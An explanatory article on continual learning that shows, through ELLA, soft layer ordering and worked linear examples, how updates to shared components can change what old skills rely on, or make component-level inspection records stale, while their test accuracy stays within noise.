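# How Updating Shared Components Can Change Old Skills While Their Test Scores Hold

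## Shared components, compositions and inspection records

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning in which models learn tasks one after another, rather than all at once from a single dataset. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (Mendez and Eaton, 2022) gives the usual example of a household robot, which has learned to recognise the plates in one kitchen, moves to a kitchen with different plates, and later has to recognise cutlery. The robot should use the old tasks to learn each new one quickly, and it should still recognise the first plates if it goes back. Deployed language models face the same problem, since new domains and formats keep arriving after release and, as *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) points out, retraining from scratch for each one costs too much.

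By default, neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the error on the current data, and nothing in that procedure protects what the network learned from earlier data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on the same digits with the pixels shuffled. The longer it trained on the shuffled digits, the worse it became at recognising the original ones.

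To measure it they keep a table of accuracies. In the version that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out, the experimenter stops after each task and tests the model on all T tasks. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j just after training on task i, so each column follows one skill from checkpoint to checkpoint. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an old task's score, averaged over the old tasks:

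BWT = [ (R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)) ] / (T − 1)

Suppose a model learns three tasks in sequence. By the end, its score on the first has fallen from 0.90 to 0.84, and its score on the second has risen from 0.88 to 0.90. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, (−0.06 + 0.02) / 2 = −0.02. A large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. On twenty tasks made of rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured −0.08 for an ordinary network that saw each task's data once and −0.40 for one that saw it five times. Their own method, which stores some old examples and blocks weight changes that would raise the error on them, scored +0.05 with one pass and −0.02 with five.

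Two remedies come up again and again in this literature. Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into training on the new one. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, stores no examples and instead penalises movement in the weights that mattered to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues minimise

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

where L_B is the error on the new task B, θ*_A,i is the value of weight i after the old task A, F_i is an estimate of how sharply the old task's error would rise if that weight moved, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight hangs on a spring fixed at its old value, and the important weights have stiffer springs. Most of the classic experiments used small networks trained from scratch. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) warns that their conclusions may not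 carry over directly to large pretrained models, where earlier studies found less forgetting, though still some.

### One set of parts, many skills

Mendez and Eaton also describe four tasks: counting the cats in a picture, locating the largest cat, locating the largest dog, and counting the dogs. A learner can do all four with a cat detector, a dog detector, a counter, and a part that finds the largest item. If it has built these parts while mastering the first three tasks, it can do the fourth just by connecting the dog detector to the counter.

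Each reusable part is a component, and the full set of them, M, is the shared basis. The recipe for one skill ("cat detector, then counter") is its composition. The general form is

skill t = composition t applied to M

which Mendez and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, write as f⁽ᵗ⁾(x) = s⁽ᵗ⁾(x, M)(x), with s⁽ᵗ⁾ as the composition for task t and x as the input. In the simplest case every component is a vector of weights and the composition is a list of coefficients: half of the first vector plus twice the second, for instance. In deeper networks the components can be whole layers, and the composition sets how much of each layer to use at each depth, or leaves that to a small gating network that decides for each input.

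Their learner handles a new task in two stages. It first freezes the components and looks for a composition of them that solves the task. Then it freezes the composition and adjusts the components, by plain further training, EWC or replay, and adds a new component if the existing ones are not enough. The stored compositions for earlier tasks can stay unchanged throughout, but those skills also depend on the components, which have changed. If learning to count dogs changes the counter, cat counting uses the changed counter too. This is much of the appeal of sharing, because a better counter improves both skills. A learner with a separate network for each task cannot have this kind of positive backward transfer.

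So an update can alter three things:

- a component, such as the counter;
- a composition, where the learner also rewrites old recipes;
- the effective model, which is the function that results from applying a skill's composition to the components as they are now.

The effective model can stay the same when both the shared component and the composition change. If an update doubles every number in a linear component and halves every coefficient on it, each skill computes exactly what it did before. The algebra of such changes belongs with the discussion of ELLA, a learner built from linear components. The effective model can also become a different function while the composition stays exactly the same.

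### Four kinds of inspection record

An inspection record is a dated statement of what a skill relied on, with the evidence for it. These records take several forms, whose claims are not all the same.

The simplest inspection record is a name given to a component. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simple pieces. They trained the split so that only a few pieces matter on any one input, and removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, has little effect on the output. One piece of an attention layer, the kind of layer that moves information between words, is active on certain copula verbs (verbs like "is"). Together with a second piece, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Such a name is a claim about what the component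 does wherever the model uses it, and so about every skill that uses it.

A list of coefficients records which components a skill uses and how heavily. It is exact and needs no extra storage, since the learner has to keep it anyway. But the list alone gives almost no information. A reader can infer something about cats from a coefficient of 0.7 on component 3 only if component 3 still detects cats.

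Attribution and ablation results are based on measurement. In an ablation, the experimenter removes or replaces a part and watches the output. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, testing GPT-2 Medium on questions about the colour of an object mentioned earlier in the text. They suspected that a few attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) carried the question's content forward. When they stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would score. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 49.9%. This is good causal evidence for one model on one set of inputs.

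Attribution methods assign each input or component a share of the credit for an output, often using gradients, and the choice of method can change the conclusion. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared the regions that chest X-ray classifiers appeared to use before and after fine-tuning (further training on the task). For InceptionV3, the overlap between the two maps was 0.78 by one attribution method and 0.64 by another. For DenseNet201, it was about 0.69 or 0.70 by both. InceptionV3's evidence was therefore more stable than DenseNet201's by the first method but less stable by the second, so an attribution record is incomplete if it omits the method.

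The last kind is a fitted probe, a tool that dates to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). An experimenter picks a layer, records its activations (the numbers the layer computes for each input), and trains a linear classifier to read a concept from them, such as whether a request is harmful. Someone who reuses a saved probe may be relying on two different claims. The first is that its weights still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second is that the model represents the difference along the probe's direction. The first can remain true when the second no longer is. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes fitted on four base models, unchanged, to models trained further from those bases. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but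 on the main prompt set the probes' AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one) changed by no more than 0.03.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a small low-rank correction to the weights, frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC in about 43% of the cases tested, compared with about 2% after quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there in a shifted form. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because how long a probe lasts seems to depend heavily on what it is trained to detect. In Duan's tests, probes for personal information failed most often, at 57% across all updates, while those trained on XSTest, the prompt set that Tsatsos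 also used, failed in only 8%.

### Silent change

A stale record is an inspection record that is no longer true of the current model. When an old skill's test accuracy collapses, people know to distrust its old records. A silent change is harder to notice. It is a change in a skill's reliance, or in what its components mean, while its old-task test accuracy stays within noise. A skill's reliance is the set of inputs or components its output depends on, as shown by changing them. A score of 90% on 1,000 test images has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a move from 90.3% to 89.8% is within noise.

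Many such changes are possible. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on the fact that many settings of a network's weights give the same performance, which is why EWC may be able to find a solution to a new task close to the old one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes the drawback that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input. Accuracy also measures only how many answers are correct, so a model that starts classifying twenty test images correctly and twenty others incorrectly has the same score as before.

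Forgetting and improvement both change the scores in the accuracy table, so neither is hidden. The X-ray study is an example of improvement. Elangovan and Ting sensibly compared maps only on images that every network had classified correctly both times, but overall AUC still rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99 during the fine-tuning.

Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "drift" for lasting changes in how a network represents a task while its performance stays the same, and uses "learning" or "forgetting" when performance changes. According to the paper, continual-learning methods that penalize changes, like EWC, or freeze parts of the network work against drift. Replay allows it, because later layers can adapt to changes in the earlier layers as long as the answers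 on the stored examples remain correct. The argument is based on a handful of experiments. If it holds, replay can preserve an old test score without keeping old inspection records accurate, though drift does not by itself mean that a skill depends on different inputs.

Incoming data can also change while a model's weights stay the same. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, distinguishes data drift, where the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, where the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Running the old and new models on the same inputs separates both kinds of drift from silent change. In Ozechi's data on card fraud, more than half of the input features shifted over time, with no detectable concept drift, and old explanations were consistently less faithful to retrained models than fresh ones were. This is a good reason to tie an explanation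 to the model that produced it, but it is not a case of silent change, because fraud detection also got markedly worse over the period (the F1 score fell by 24% to 30%).

Silent change has two forms, which call for different reactions. One is changed reliance. Suppose that every cat in the test pictures sits on a sofa, and an update makes the cat detector respond to upholstery instead of ears and whiskers. The count is still right on every test picture and the coefficient list for cat counting is unchanged, but the effective model is a different function. A decorrelated test, which separates two cues that always occur together in the ordinary data, would expose the change immediately by using pictures of cats on grass and of empty sofas.

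The other form is re-description. Here the components and the compositions change together in such a way that the effective model stays the same on every input. No test of inputs and outputs will find a difference, decorrelated or otherwise, because the behaviour has none. A record of which inputs the skill depends on remains true. A component's name or a list of coefficients may now be wrong, and so may an ablation result, since removing "component 3" now removes something else. Treating a re-description as a change in the skill raises a false alarm, and dismissing a changed reliance as mere re-description is the worse mistake of the two. (Which checks catch a stale record of each kind is a question for the end, after the cases.)

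### Why anyone inspects by components

Even if component-level records are this fragile, they can save work because one record may apply to several tasks. Merullo and colleagues observe that if a model handled every task in its own way, explaining each task would leave us no better off than having the full model. They found that the colour questions and a quite different task, working out who receives a gift in a sentence with two names, shared 25 of the 32 attention heads that mattered most, or 78%. A description of one of those shared heads therefore helps explain both tasks. The 78% figure depends on the cutoff for "mattered most" (they took the top 2%), and they concede that overlap is hard to quantify.

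The saving grows with the number of skills. If a hundred skills are built from ten components, with three components to a skill, ten names and a hundred short lists replace a hundred separate explanations. The average component is then part of thirty skills, so a single update to it puts the records of all thirty in doubt, including those of skills that nobody was training at the time. The records may still be accurate, since an update can leave intact what they described. Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Bushnaq and colleagues can settle how often that happens, because both took apart models that had finished training, and the question requires studying learners whose components are still changing.

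## ELLA: linear skills built from one shared basis

Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), in *ELLA*, present a learner simple enough that anyone can work out on paper what an update does to an old skill. ELLA stands for Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm, and its skills are linear. The output for an input x is a weighted sum of the input's features, xᵀθ, so the weight vector θ is the whole skill. ELLA builds the weight vector for each task t from shared parts:

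θ_t = L s_t

L is a matrix with d rows, one for each input feature, and k columns, which are the components. The vector s_t holds k coefficients and is the skill's composition, or code. In one test problem, each task is to predict exam marks at one London school. One component might put most of its weight on a pupil's verbal reasoning band, and each school's code would set how much of that component to use.

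### How ELLA learns a task

The model of shared components comes from Kumar and Daumé (2012), in *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning*, whose method, GO-MTL, trains on all tasks at once. ELLA uses nearly the same objective, averaged over the T tasks seen so far:

(1/T) Σ_t min over s_t of [ error of L s_t on task t + μ‖s_t‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖²

‖s_t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Penalising it pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, so each skill uses only a few components. ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries of L, and penalising it keeps the components from growing without limit.

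Kumar and Daumé minimise this by alternately solving for every code with L fixed and for L with the codes fixed, until the values change little. Every round uses all the data and all the codes, so rounds take more computation as tasks are added. ELLA takes two shortcuts to reduce this computation.

One shortcut replaces each task's data with a summary. The summary consists of θ̂_t, the best weights for that task on its own, and D_t, a matrix that records how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from θ̂_t in each direction. The error term becomes

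(θ̂_t − L s_t)ᵀ D_t (θ̂_t − L s_t)

For linear regression, D_t is proportional to the sum of xxᵀ over the task's training inputs, and the replacement is exact. ELLA's term for an old regression task therefore equals, up to constants, the error computed by replaying all of that task's training data.

The other shortcut is that ELLA solves for the code s_t when it receives data for task t and doesn't update it while training on other tasks. Ruvolo and Eaton state this twice, and *Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance* (Isele, Rostami and Eaton, 2017) describes the algorithm the same way. If a task comes back with more data, ELLA solves for its code again.

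When a new task arrives, the steps are:

1. Fit θ̂_t on the new data alone and compute D_t.
2. Restart any component whose entries are all zero, either at random or at one of the single-task solutions.
3. Hold L fixed and solve for the new code s_t.
4. Hold all the codes fixed and solve for L.

The last step has a closed form. If vec(L) is the columns of L stacked into one long vector, the new basis is vec(L) = A⁻¹b, where

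A = λI + (1/T) Σ_t (s_t s_tᵀ) ⊗ D_t

b = (1/T) Σ_t vec(D_t θ̂_t s_tᵀ)

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. ELLA keeps both sums as running totals, so it never has to return to an old task. But step 4 can change any column of L, which also changes every old skill that uses that column.

Ruvolo and Eaton prove that if tasks come independently from one distribution, the objective with old codes left fixed and the objective with every code solved afresh converge as tasks accumulate. Leaving old codes fixed therefore makes little difference to the objective in the long run. They also show that the change in L from one new task shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The hundredth task should therefore disturb the basis much less than the second, which helps anyone who relies on earlier inspection records. This does not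 limit the total movement, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound.

### What the experiments found

Ruvolo and Eaton tested ELLA on four problems. The synthetic problem had 100 regression tasks, each with 100 examples and 13 features, built from six hidden components. The land-mine problem was to detect mines from radar features in 29 regions, with 14,820 examples in all. The facial problem had 21 tasks, each to recognise one of three facial movements in one of seven people. The exam data covered 15,362 pupils in 139 London schools. Ruvolo and Eaton randomly split each dataset into training and test halves ten times, and gave ELLA the tasks in 100 random orders.

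| Problem | Measure | Batch training (GO-MTL) | ELLA, relative to batch | Separate models, relative to batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines | AUC | 0.7802 | 99.73% | 97.97% |
| Facial movements | AUC | 0.6577 | 99.37% | 97.34% |
| Synthetic | root-mean-square error | 1.084 | 97.74% | 92.91% |
| London schools | root-mean-square error | 10.10 | 98.90% | 97.20% |

ELLA nearly matched batch training and was at least 1,350 times faster over a whole sequence of tasks. The comparison somewhat favored the other methods, because Ruvolo and Eaton chose ELLA's settings using training data and the other methods' settings using test performance. ELLA's advantage over separate models was modest on the three real problems, and for facial movements it was well within the reported standard deviations.

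They also measured backward transfer (which they call reverse transfer) at each position in the task sequence. It was reliably positive on all four problems and largest for the tasks learned first, when the basis had been trained on the least data. With few exceptions, later learning did not lower old scores. The gains were small. The vertical axis of their plot goes up to 0.03 AUC for land mines and 0.2 of an exam mark for the schools, where the typical error is about ten marks.

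Since the old codes had not changed, all of these gains came from changes to L. So updating L in ELLA changes the functions that old skills compute, and in these experiments the changes usually helped.

### When a change to the basis is invisible

Suppose ELLA has learned task A, and a later update changes the basis from L to L + ΔL. Put the old inputs in a matrix X_A, one per row. The old skill's outputs were X_A L s_A and are now X_A (L + ΔL) s_A. They are identical exactly when

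X_A ΔL s_A = 0

The space of updates that satisfy this is large. ΔL has dk entries. Let r be the rank of X_A, which is the number of independent directions that the old inputs span. If s_A is not zero, the condition imposes r independent constraints, so the free space has dimension dk − r. It divides into two parts with very different consequences:

dk − r = d(k − 1) + (d − r)

In the first part, which has dimension d(k − 1), ΔL s_A is itself zero, so the components change but skill A's effective model does not. This part includes any change to components that skill A does not use, as well as changes that cancel out. For example, if the code is (1, 1), an update can add a vector to the first component and subtract the same vector from the second.

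The remaining d − r dimensions are the worrying ones. There, ΔL s_A is a nonzero vector δ orthogonal to every old input, so the skill's weights change but its outputs differ only on inputs outside the span of the old ones. With 27 features, five components and old inputs of rank 20, L can change in 135 − 20 = 115 independent directions without affecting the skill's outputs on the old inputs. The skill's weights stay the same in 108 of these directions and change in the other 7.

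Each additional old task adds constraints. If several old tasks have inputs that span the same r directions and codes that together span all k dimensions, the free space shrinks to k(d − r) dimensions, or 35 in the same example. It disappears only when r = d.

A classifier has more room still, because its accuracy depends only on which side of zero the output falls. No old binary decision changes if

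|xᵀΔL s_A| < |xᵀL s_A|

at every test point x. The right-hand side is the margin, the distance between the output and a change of answer. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since a shift that pushes an output further from zero is harmless however large it is. If every margin is above zero, a small enough change in any of the dk directions passes, even when r = d and no exact null direction exists.

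### A skill that switches cues

The smallest example has two input features, x1 and x2, and one component, with both codes equal to 1, so L is the weight vector of each skill. In the old task's data, the two features are either both 1 or both −1, and the correct label is x1. The component starts at (1, 0), so the old skill initially uses only x1.

In a new task, the features vary independently and the target is 0.2x1 + 0.8x2. Moving the component to (0.2, 0.8) fits the target exactly.

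| Input (x1, x2) | Old task's label | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show the only kinds of input in the old data. Nothing in them changes, and replay loss is zero before and after the update. The last two rows are a decorrelated test, where old-task accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. In the derivation's terms, δ = (−0.8, 0.8) is perpendicular to both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the free space has dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

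Any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the old data as well as the assumed start at (1, 0), and ELLA's penalty on L would by itself pull the component towards an even split, close to (0.5, 0.5). If the component starts from the even split, the update still changes the skill from equal use of both features to heavy use of the second, without changing its test score.

The other assumption is that the new task's code is 1. ELLA computes each new code before it updates the basis, and with the component at (1, 0) and negligible penalties, the new code would be 0.2. With codes of 1 and 0.2, the formula for L moves the component to about (−0.96, 2.04). The new task then fits badly, but the old skill changes even more. It still answers every old input correctly, with an output of 1.08 times the label, but it outputs −3 times the label on inputs where the features disagree, so it gets all of those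 wrong. With the smallest λ that Ruvolo and Eaton tried in 2013, about 0.007, the component moves to (−0.36, 1.43), and the old skill again gets every conflicting input wrong. The silent change therefore occurs even without the assumed code, although the component no longer fits both tasks exactly.

### Why replaying old data cannot detect it

Replay computes the old task's error from the outputs on stored old inputs. If X_A δ = 0, the update leaves those outputs unchanged, so the error is also unchanged for any labels and loss function. Storing more examples does not help if the two cues agree in all of them, because a matrix with a million rows of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) still has rank 1. Held-out test data from the same source do not reveal the change either.

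*Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning* (2023) reports something similar in trained networks. In tasks with misleading correlations, it compared accuracy on test data like the training data with accuracy on shifted data. The size of the replay memory did not seem to affect the gap between the two. A probe trained on both kinds of data did well on both, so the networks' internal representations contained the information needed for the task, but the final classifier failed to use it.

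ELLA stores D_t instead of examples, with the same result. For regression, a change in a direction at right angles to every old input adds nothing to (θ̂_t − L s_t)ᵀ D_t (θ̂_t − L s_t). For classification, ELLA weights each example by how uncertain the model is about it, but the weights are all positive, so changes in the same directions still add nothing. Only the λ penalty limits these changes, and it pulls every component towards zero regardless of what the old skill relied on.

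EWC would resist the switch of cues because it is cruder and treats each weight separately. Changing either weight alone raises the error on the old data, so EWC strongly penalises changes to both, including the joint change that does not raise the replay loss. Van der Veldt and colleagues drew the same contrast between EWC and replay.

### The same skill under a new description

Now take two components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an old skill with code (1, 0). An inspector could truthfully record that the skill uses only component 1. Suppose an update rotates both components by 45°, to (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), and changes the code to (0.707, −0.707). The effective model is

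0.707 × (0.707, 0.707) − 0.707 × (−0.707, 0.707) = (1, 0)

which is the same as before on every possible input. The skill still depends on x1 alone, but "uses only component 1" is now false. An old ablation result is out of date too. Removing component 1 used to leave the weights at (0, 0), and now it leaves (0.5, −0.5).

In general, for any invertible k × k matrix R, replacing L with LR and every code s_t with R⁻¹s_t leaves all the skills unchanged. ELLA's penalties narrow the choice among these descriptions. A rotation doesn't change ‖L‖², but this one raises ‖s‖₁ from 1 to 1.41, so the original description has a lower objective value and minimising the objective would tend to reverse the rotation. Swapping the order of components, or flipping the sign of a component and its coefficients, doesn't change the objective. With six components, this gives 46,080 equally good descriptions of the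 same skills.

Some evidence suggests that the sparsity penalty does determine a description in practice. Kumar and Daumé generated 30 tasks in three groups, each task built from two of four hidden components, and checked whether their method recovered which components each task used. It did so for most tasks, and when they allowed a fifth component, the method left it unused. In the middle group, whose two components were also shared with the other groups, the method gave a few tasks sizeable coefficients on components they did not use.

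ELLA as published cannot carry out the full rotation because it does not rewrite old codes to compensate. Rotating L while leaving the old code at (1, 0) would change the skill to (0.707, 0.707), which is a real change in reliance. Re-description can still occur when an old task returns with new data, or when the components change in ways that cancel out under a fixed code, which is possible in d(k − 1) directions. In the second case, the coefficients stay the same but the components' names no longer fit them.

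A year later, Ruvolo and Eaton (2014), in *Online Multi-Task Learning via Sparse Dictionary Optimization*, conceded that fixed codes "may adversely affect performance", since a skill cannot adjust as its components become more refined. Their variant ELLA-SVD updates a component together with every nonzero coefficient on it. It did best of four versions on land mines, but on the exam data its average score fell as it learned more schools. They traced this to an averaging step that suits tasks with similar inputs, which the schools do not have. (APD and Share, covered later, rewrite old coefficients in neural networks.)

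### Do real data leave room for this?

One objection is that real features are never perfectly tied together. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) calls it unrealistic to expect an exact null space in a deep network, and points out that methods using an approximate one allow interference that accumulates over tasks. Some methods related to ELLA assume there are no null directions. *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (2017), which spreads ELLA over several learners, assumes that D_t is strictly positive definite, so every change of weights is penalized.

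Yet exact null directions do occur in one of ELLA's own test problems, the London data. ELLA inherited its encoding of the data from Kumar and Daumé, who followed Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil. This encoding gives each category its own yes-or-no feature. Within a girls' school, the feature "girls' school" is 1 for every pupil, like the constant feature that supplies the intercept. An update can therefore shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction in that school. The three features for a pupil's verbal reasoning band also always sum to 1, which gives another null direction in every school.

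The marks predicted for that school's pupils stay the same, and no pupil there attends a boys' school. But the change matters if someone has recorded a conclusion about which attributes are important. Argyriou and colleagues drew such a conclusion from their own model when they remarked that no school-specific attribute had any noticeable significance. Because those attributes are constant within a school in any one year, the result may partly reflect which of several equivalent solutions their penalty selected.

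Sharing also gives old skills some protection against these changes. Moving weight from the intercept to "girls' school" in a shared component changes the predictions for every mixed or boys' school that uses the component, and ELLA's objective includes the resulting errors. An update can therefore make such a change without raising the objective only if the change doesn't increase the error of any skill that uses the component, or if later codes compensate for it.

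Old accuracy can hold through an update even when the features are not exactly tied. If x2 in the two-feature example equals x1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the old inputs have full rank and no null direction. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.8) then shifts the old outputs by a root-mean-square 0.08, against a margin of 1. An answer would flip only if the noise were more than twelve standard deviations from zero, so old accuracy stays at 100% for practical purposes. Replay loss rises from 0 to 0.0064, but staying at (1, 0) would leave an error of 1.28 on the new task. An update that weighs the two tasks equally ends at about (0.203, 0.795), with most of the weight on the new cue.

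Such near-ties seem to be common. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites a comparison on tumour gene data in which different families of classifier reached similar accuracy with substantially different top-ranked genes. In a simulated test in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), a search for near-optimal sparse models picked feature 599 when the true signal was feature 600, and gave the two similar importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes such cases geometrically as ridges in the error surface, along which importance moves from one feature to another without changing the quality of the model. All three papers concern sets of alternative models for the same data, so they show that importance can shift while model quality holds, but not that updating a shared component will cause such a shift.

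One continual learner uses this room on purpose. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, collect the old inputs to each layer of a network and find the directions in which those inputs have the least energy, meaning the smallest singular values. They then confine all new learning to those directions. For every old input x to a layer, the layer's output can change by at most

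‖xᵀΔW‖ ≤ ε₁ ‖I‖ ‖V‖

where ΔW is the update, ε₁ is the cutoff for a "small" singular value, I is the matrix of old inputs and V holds the newly trained weights. For a single linear classifier, no old answer changes while this bound is below the smallest old margin. Pham and colleagues report competitive accuracy and low forgetting on three image benchmarks, so the near-null directions had enough room for new image tasks. Their bound covers old inputs only. An input with a large part in those directions can receive a very different output, and that is the sort of input a decorrelated test would contain.

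### What ELLA's scores leave out

Every result in the 2013 paper is an AUC, a root-mean-square error or a running time. Each task's data was split randomly in half for training and testing, so cues that are correlated in the training data are also correlated in the test data. Ruvolo and Eaton did not test old skills on decorrelated inputs, compare a component's weights before and after later tasks, or count how many individual predictions changed. They set out to show that ELLA was fast and accurate, which did not require these checks. Old skills are even harder to judge from the learning curves in their 2014 paper, because each point averages performance on tasks already learned and tasks still to come.

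The scores can also stay nearly the same when the outputs change. Outputs can move a long way without affecting an AUC, as long as their ranking holds. On the exam data, suppose later tasks shifted a school's predictions by one mark per pupil, in directions unrelated to the existing errors. The error would rise from the batch figure of 10.10 to √(10.10² + 1²), or about 10.15. This increase of 0.05 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.066 that Ruvolo and Eaton report for the batch figure.

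A rise in an old score from reverse transfer shows that the skill improved on data like the old data. If the score barely changes, the skill may have stayed the same or may now rely on a different cue. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) argues more generally that average accuracy and backward transfer do not distinguish success based on robust features from success based on spurious ones.

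Comparing how much the old and new models rely on each feature would not have needed new data. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes setting one input feature at a time to a baseline value, measuring how far the output for the chosen class drops, and subtracting the old model's result from the new one's. In the two-feature example, setting x2 to 0 in the old input (1, 1) does not lower the output before the update, but lowers it by 0.8 afterwards. Replay did not reveal this change, even though it used the same input, because it never altered the features separately.

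For linear skills, an even smaller record is enough. ELLA overwrites L with each new task, so the components that a saved code refers to are lost. Saving the product L s_t as well takes 27 numbers for each London school. Subtracting this saved product from the current one gives δ exactly, including any part that could not be detected from the school's own data.

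## Modular networks whose layers keep being adapted

Mendez and Eaton's 2020 learner applies ELLA's split between shared components and task-specific compositions to deep networks. In ELLA, a skill is a single product of components and coefficients, short enough to save whole. A deep network passes its input through successive nonlinear layers, so no single product captures a skill, and recovering the old effective model later requires a saved copy of the old layers.

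### Assimilation, accommodation and expansion

Mendez and Eaton name the two stages of their learner after Piaget's theory of intellectual development. In the first, assimilation, the learner learns how to combine frozen components for a new task. It then adapts the components in a stage called accommodation, which can include adding a new component, called expansion. Assimilation comes first because changing the components before learning how to use them on the new task could ruin them for earlier tasks.

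In the experiments, the learner first trains four components jointly on the first four tasks, whose compositions are random and stay fixed. Each later task gets 100 epochs, or passes through its training data. The first 99 are assimilation and the last is adaptation. With replay, the last pass also includes 32 stored examples from each earlier task. When each task is to tell two handwritten digits apart, the last pass on the tenth task uses about 9,500 new images and 288 old ones, so the old tasks supply roughly 3% of the data used to update their own components.

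To decide whether to add a component, the learner trains with a candidate switched on and off at alternate steps. It keeps the candidate if using it improves validation accuracy on the new task by at least 5% in relative terms. Older compositions don't use the new component, so adding it doesn't affect them.

Mendez and Eaton also varied how often the layers were adapted, and accuracy was generally best when adaptation was rare. Rare adaptation also helps anyone inspecting the network, because with a single adaptation pass per task, their old records can become outdated only once per task.

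### Old compositions on new layers

Most of their deep networks use soft layer ordering, a design that Meyerson and Miikkulainen introduced in *Beyond Shared Hierarchies* (2017) for tasks trained together. Every component is a whole layer, and any layer can appear at any depth. For task t, with depths numbered from the input:

h₀ = E_t(x)

h_j = Σ_i ψ_ij σ(φ_iᵀ h_{j−1}), for j = 1, …, k

output = D_t(h_k)

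E_t and D_t are the task's input and output transformations, φ_i holds the weights of component i, and σ is a nonlinear function. The composition is the table of coefficients ψ_ij, which sum to one at each depth. A skill might take 70% of its first step from component 2 and 30% from component 4, then use component 2 again at the third step.

After an adaptation pass, φ_i has become φ_i′ and the old skill computes

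h_j′ = Σ_i ψ_ij σ(φ_i′ᵀ h′_{j−1})

The coefficients stay the same, but the layers have changed, and so have the activations that reach them beyond the first depth. Because a skill can use one layer several times, a small change can compound. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a factor, and later training raises that factor from 1 to 1.1. A skill that uses the layer at all four depths would then produce outputs 46% larger (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). A classifier that picks the larger of two scores would still give the same answers if both scores grew by 46%.

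As in ELLA, keeping old compositions fixed leaves little room for re-description. If an old skill uses a component, changing that component will therefore usually change the skill's output on some inputs. The old test images may not be among those inputs, because a layer can have null directions, as ELLA's basis can.

### High scores, unknown movement

Mendez and Eaton tested soft layer ordering on five image collections, with ten random seeds each. MNIST and Fashion each had ten tasks, which involved telling apart two digits or two types of clothing. CUB had 20 tasks with ten bird species each, CIFAR had 20 tasks with five everyday classes each, and Omniglot had 50 tasks, one per alphabet. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, with the final number of components in brackets where the learner could add them.

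| Components after the first four tasks | MNIST | Fashion | CUB | CIFAR | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted with replay, none added | 96.5% | 95.9% | 80.6% | 58.7% | 71.2% |
| Adapted with replay, additions allowed | 97.6% (5.2) | 96.6% (4.9) | 79.0% (5.9) | 77.6% (19.1) | 71.7% (9.3) |
| Frozen, none added | 84.1% | 86.3% | 80.1% | 48.8% | 63.0% |
| Frozen, additions allowed | 99.1% (10.0) | 97.3% (8.8) | 78.3% (6.5) | 78.4% (19.1) | 71.0% (10.2) |

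These networks were small even for 2020, with layers of 64 units for the digit tasks. In the learning curves for MNIST and Fashion, the two-stage method lost almost no accuracy on old tasks as it learned later ones, while a baseline that trained components and the new composition together lost accuracy on its early tasks. On CIFAR, however, the baseline with replay reached 65.8%, compared with 58.7% for the two-stage learner with a fixed set of components.

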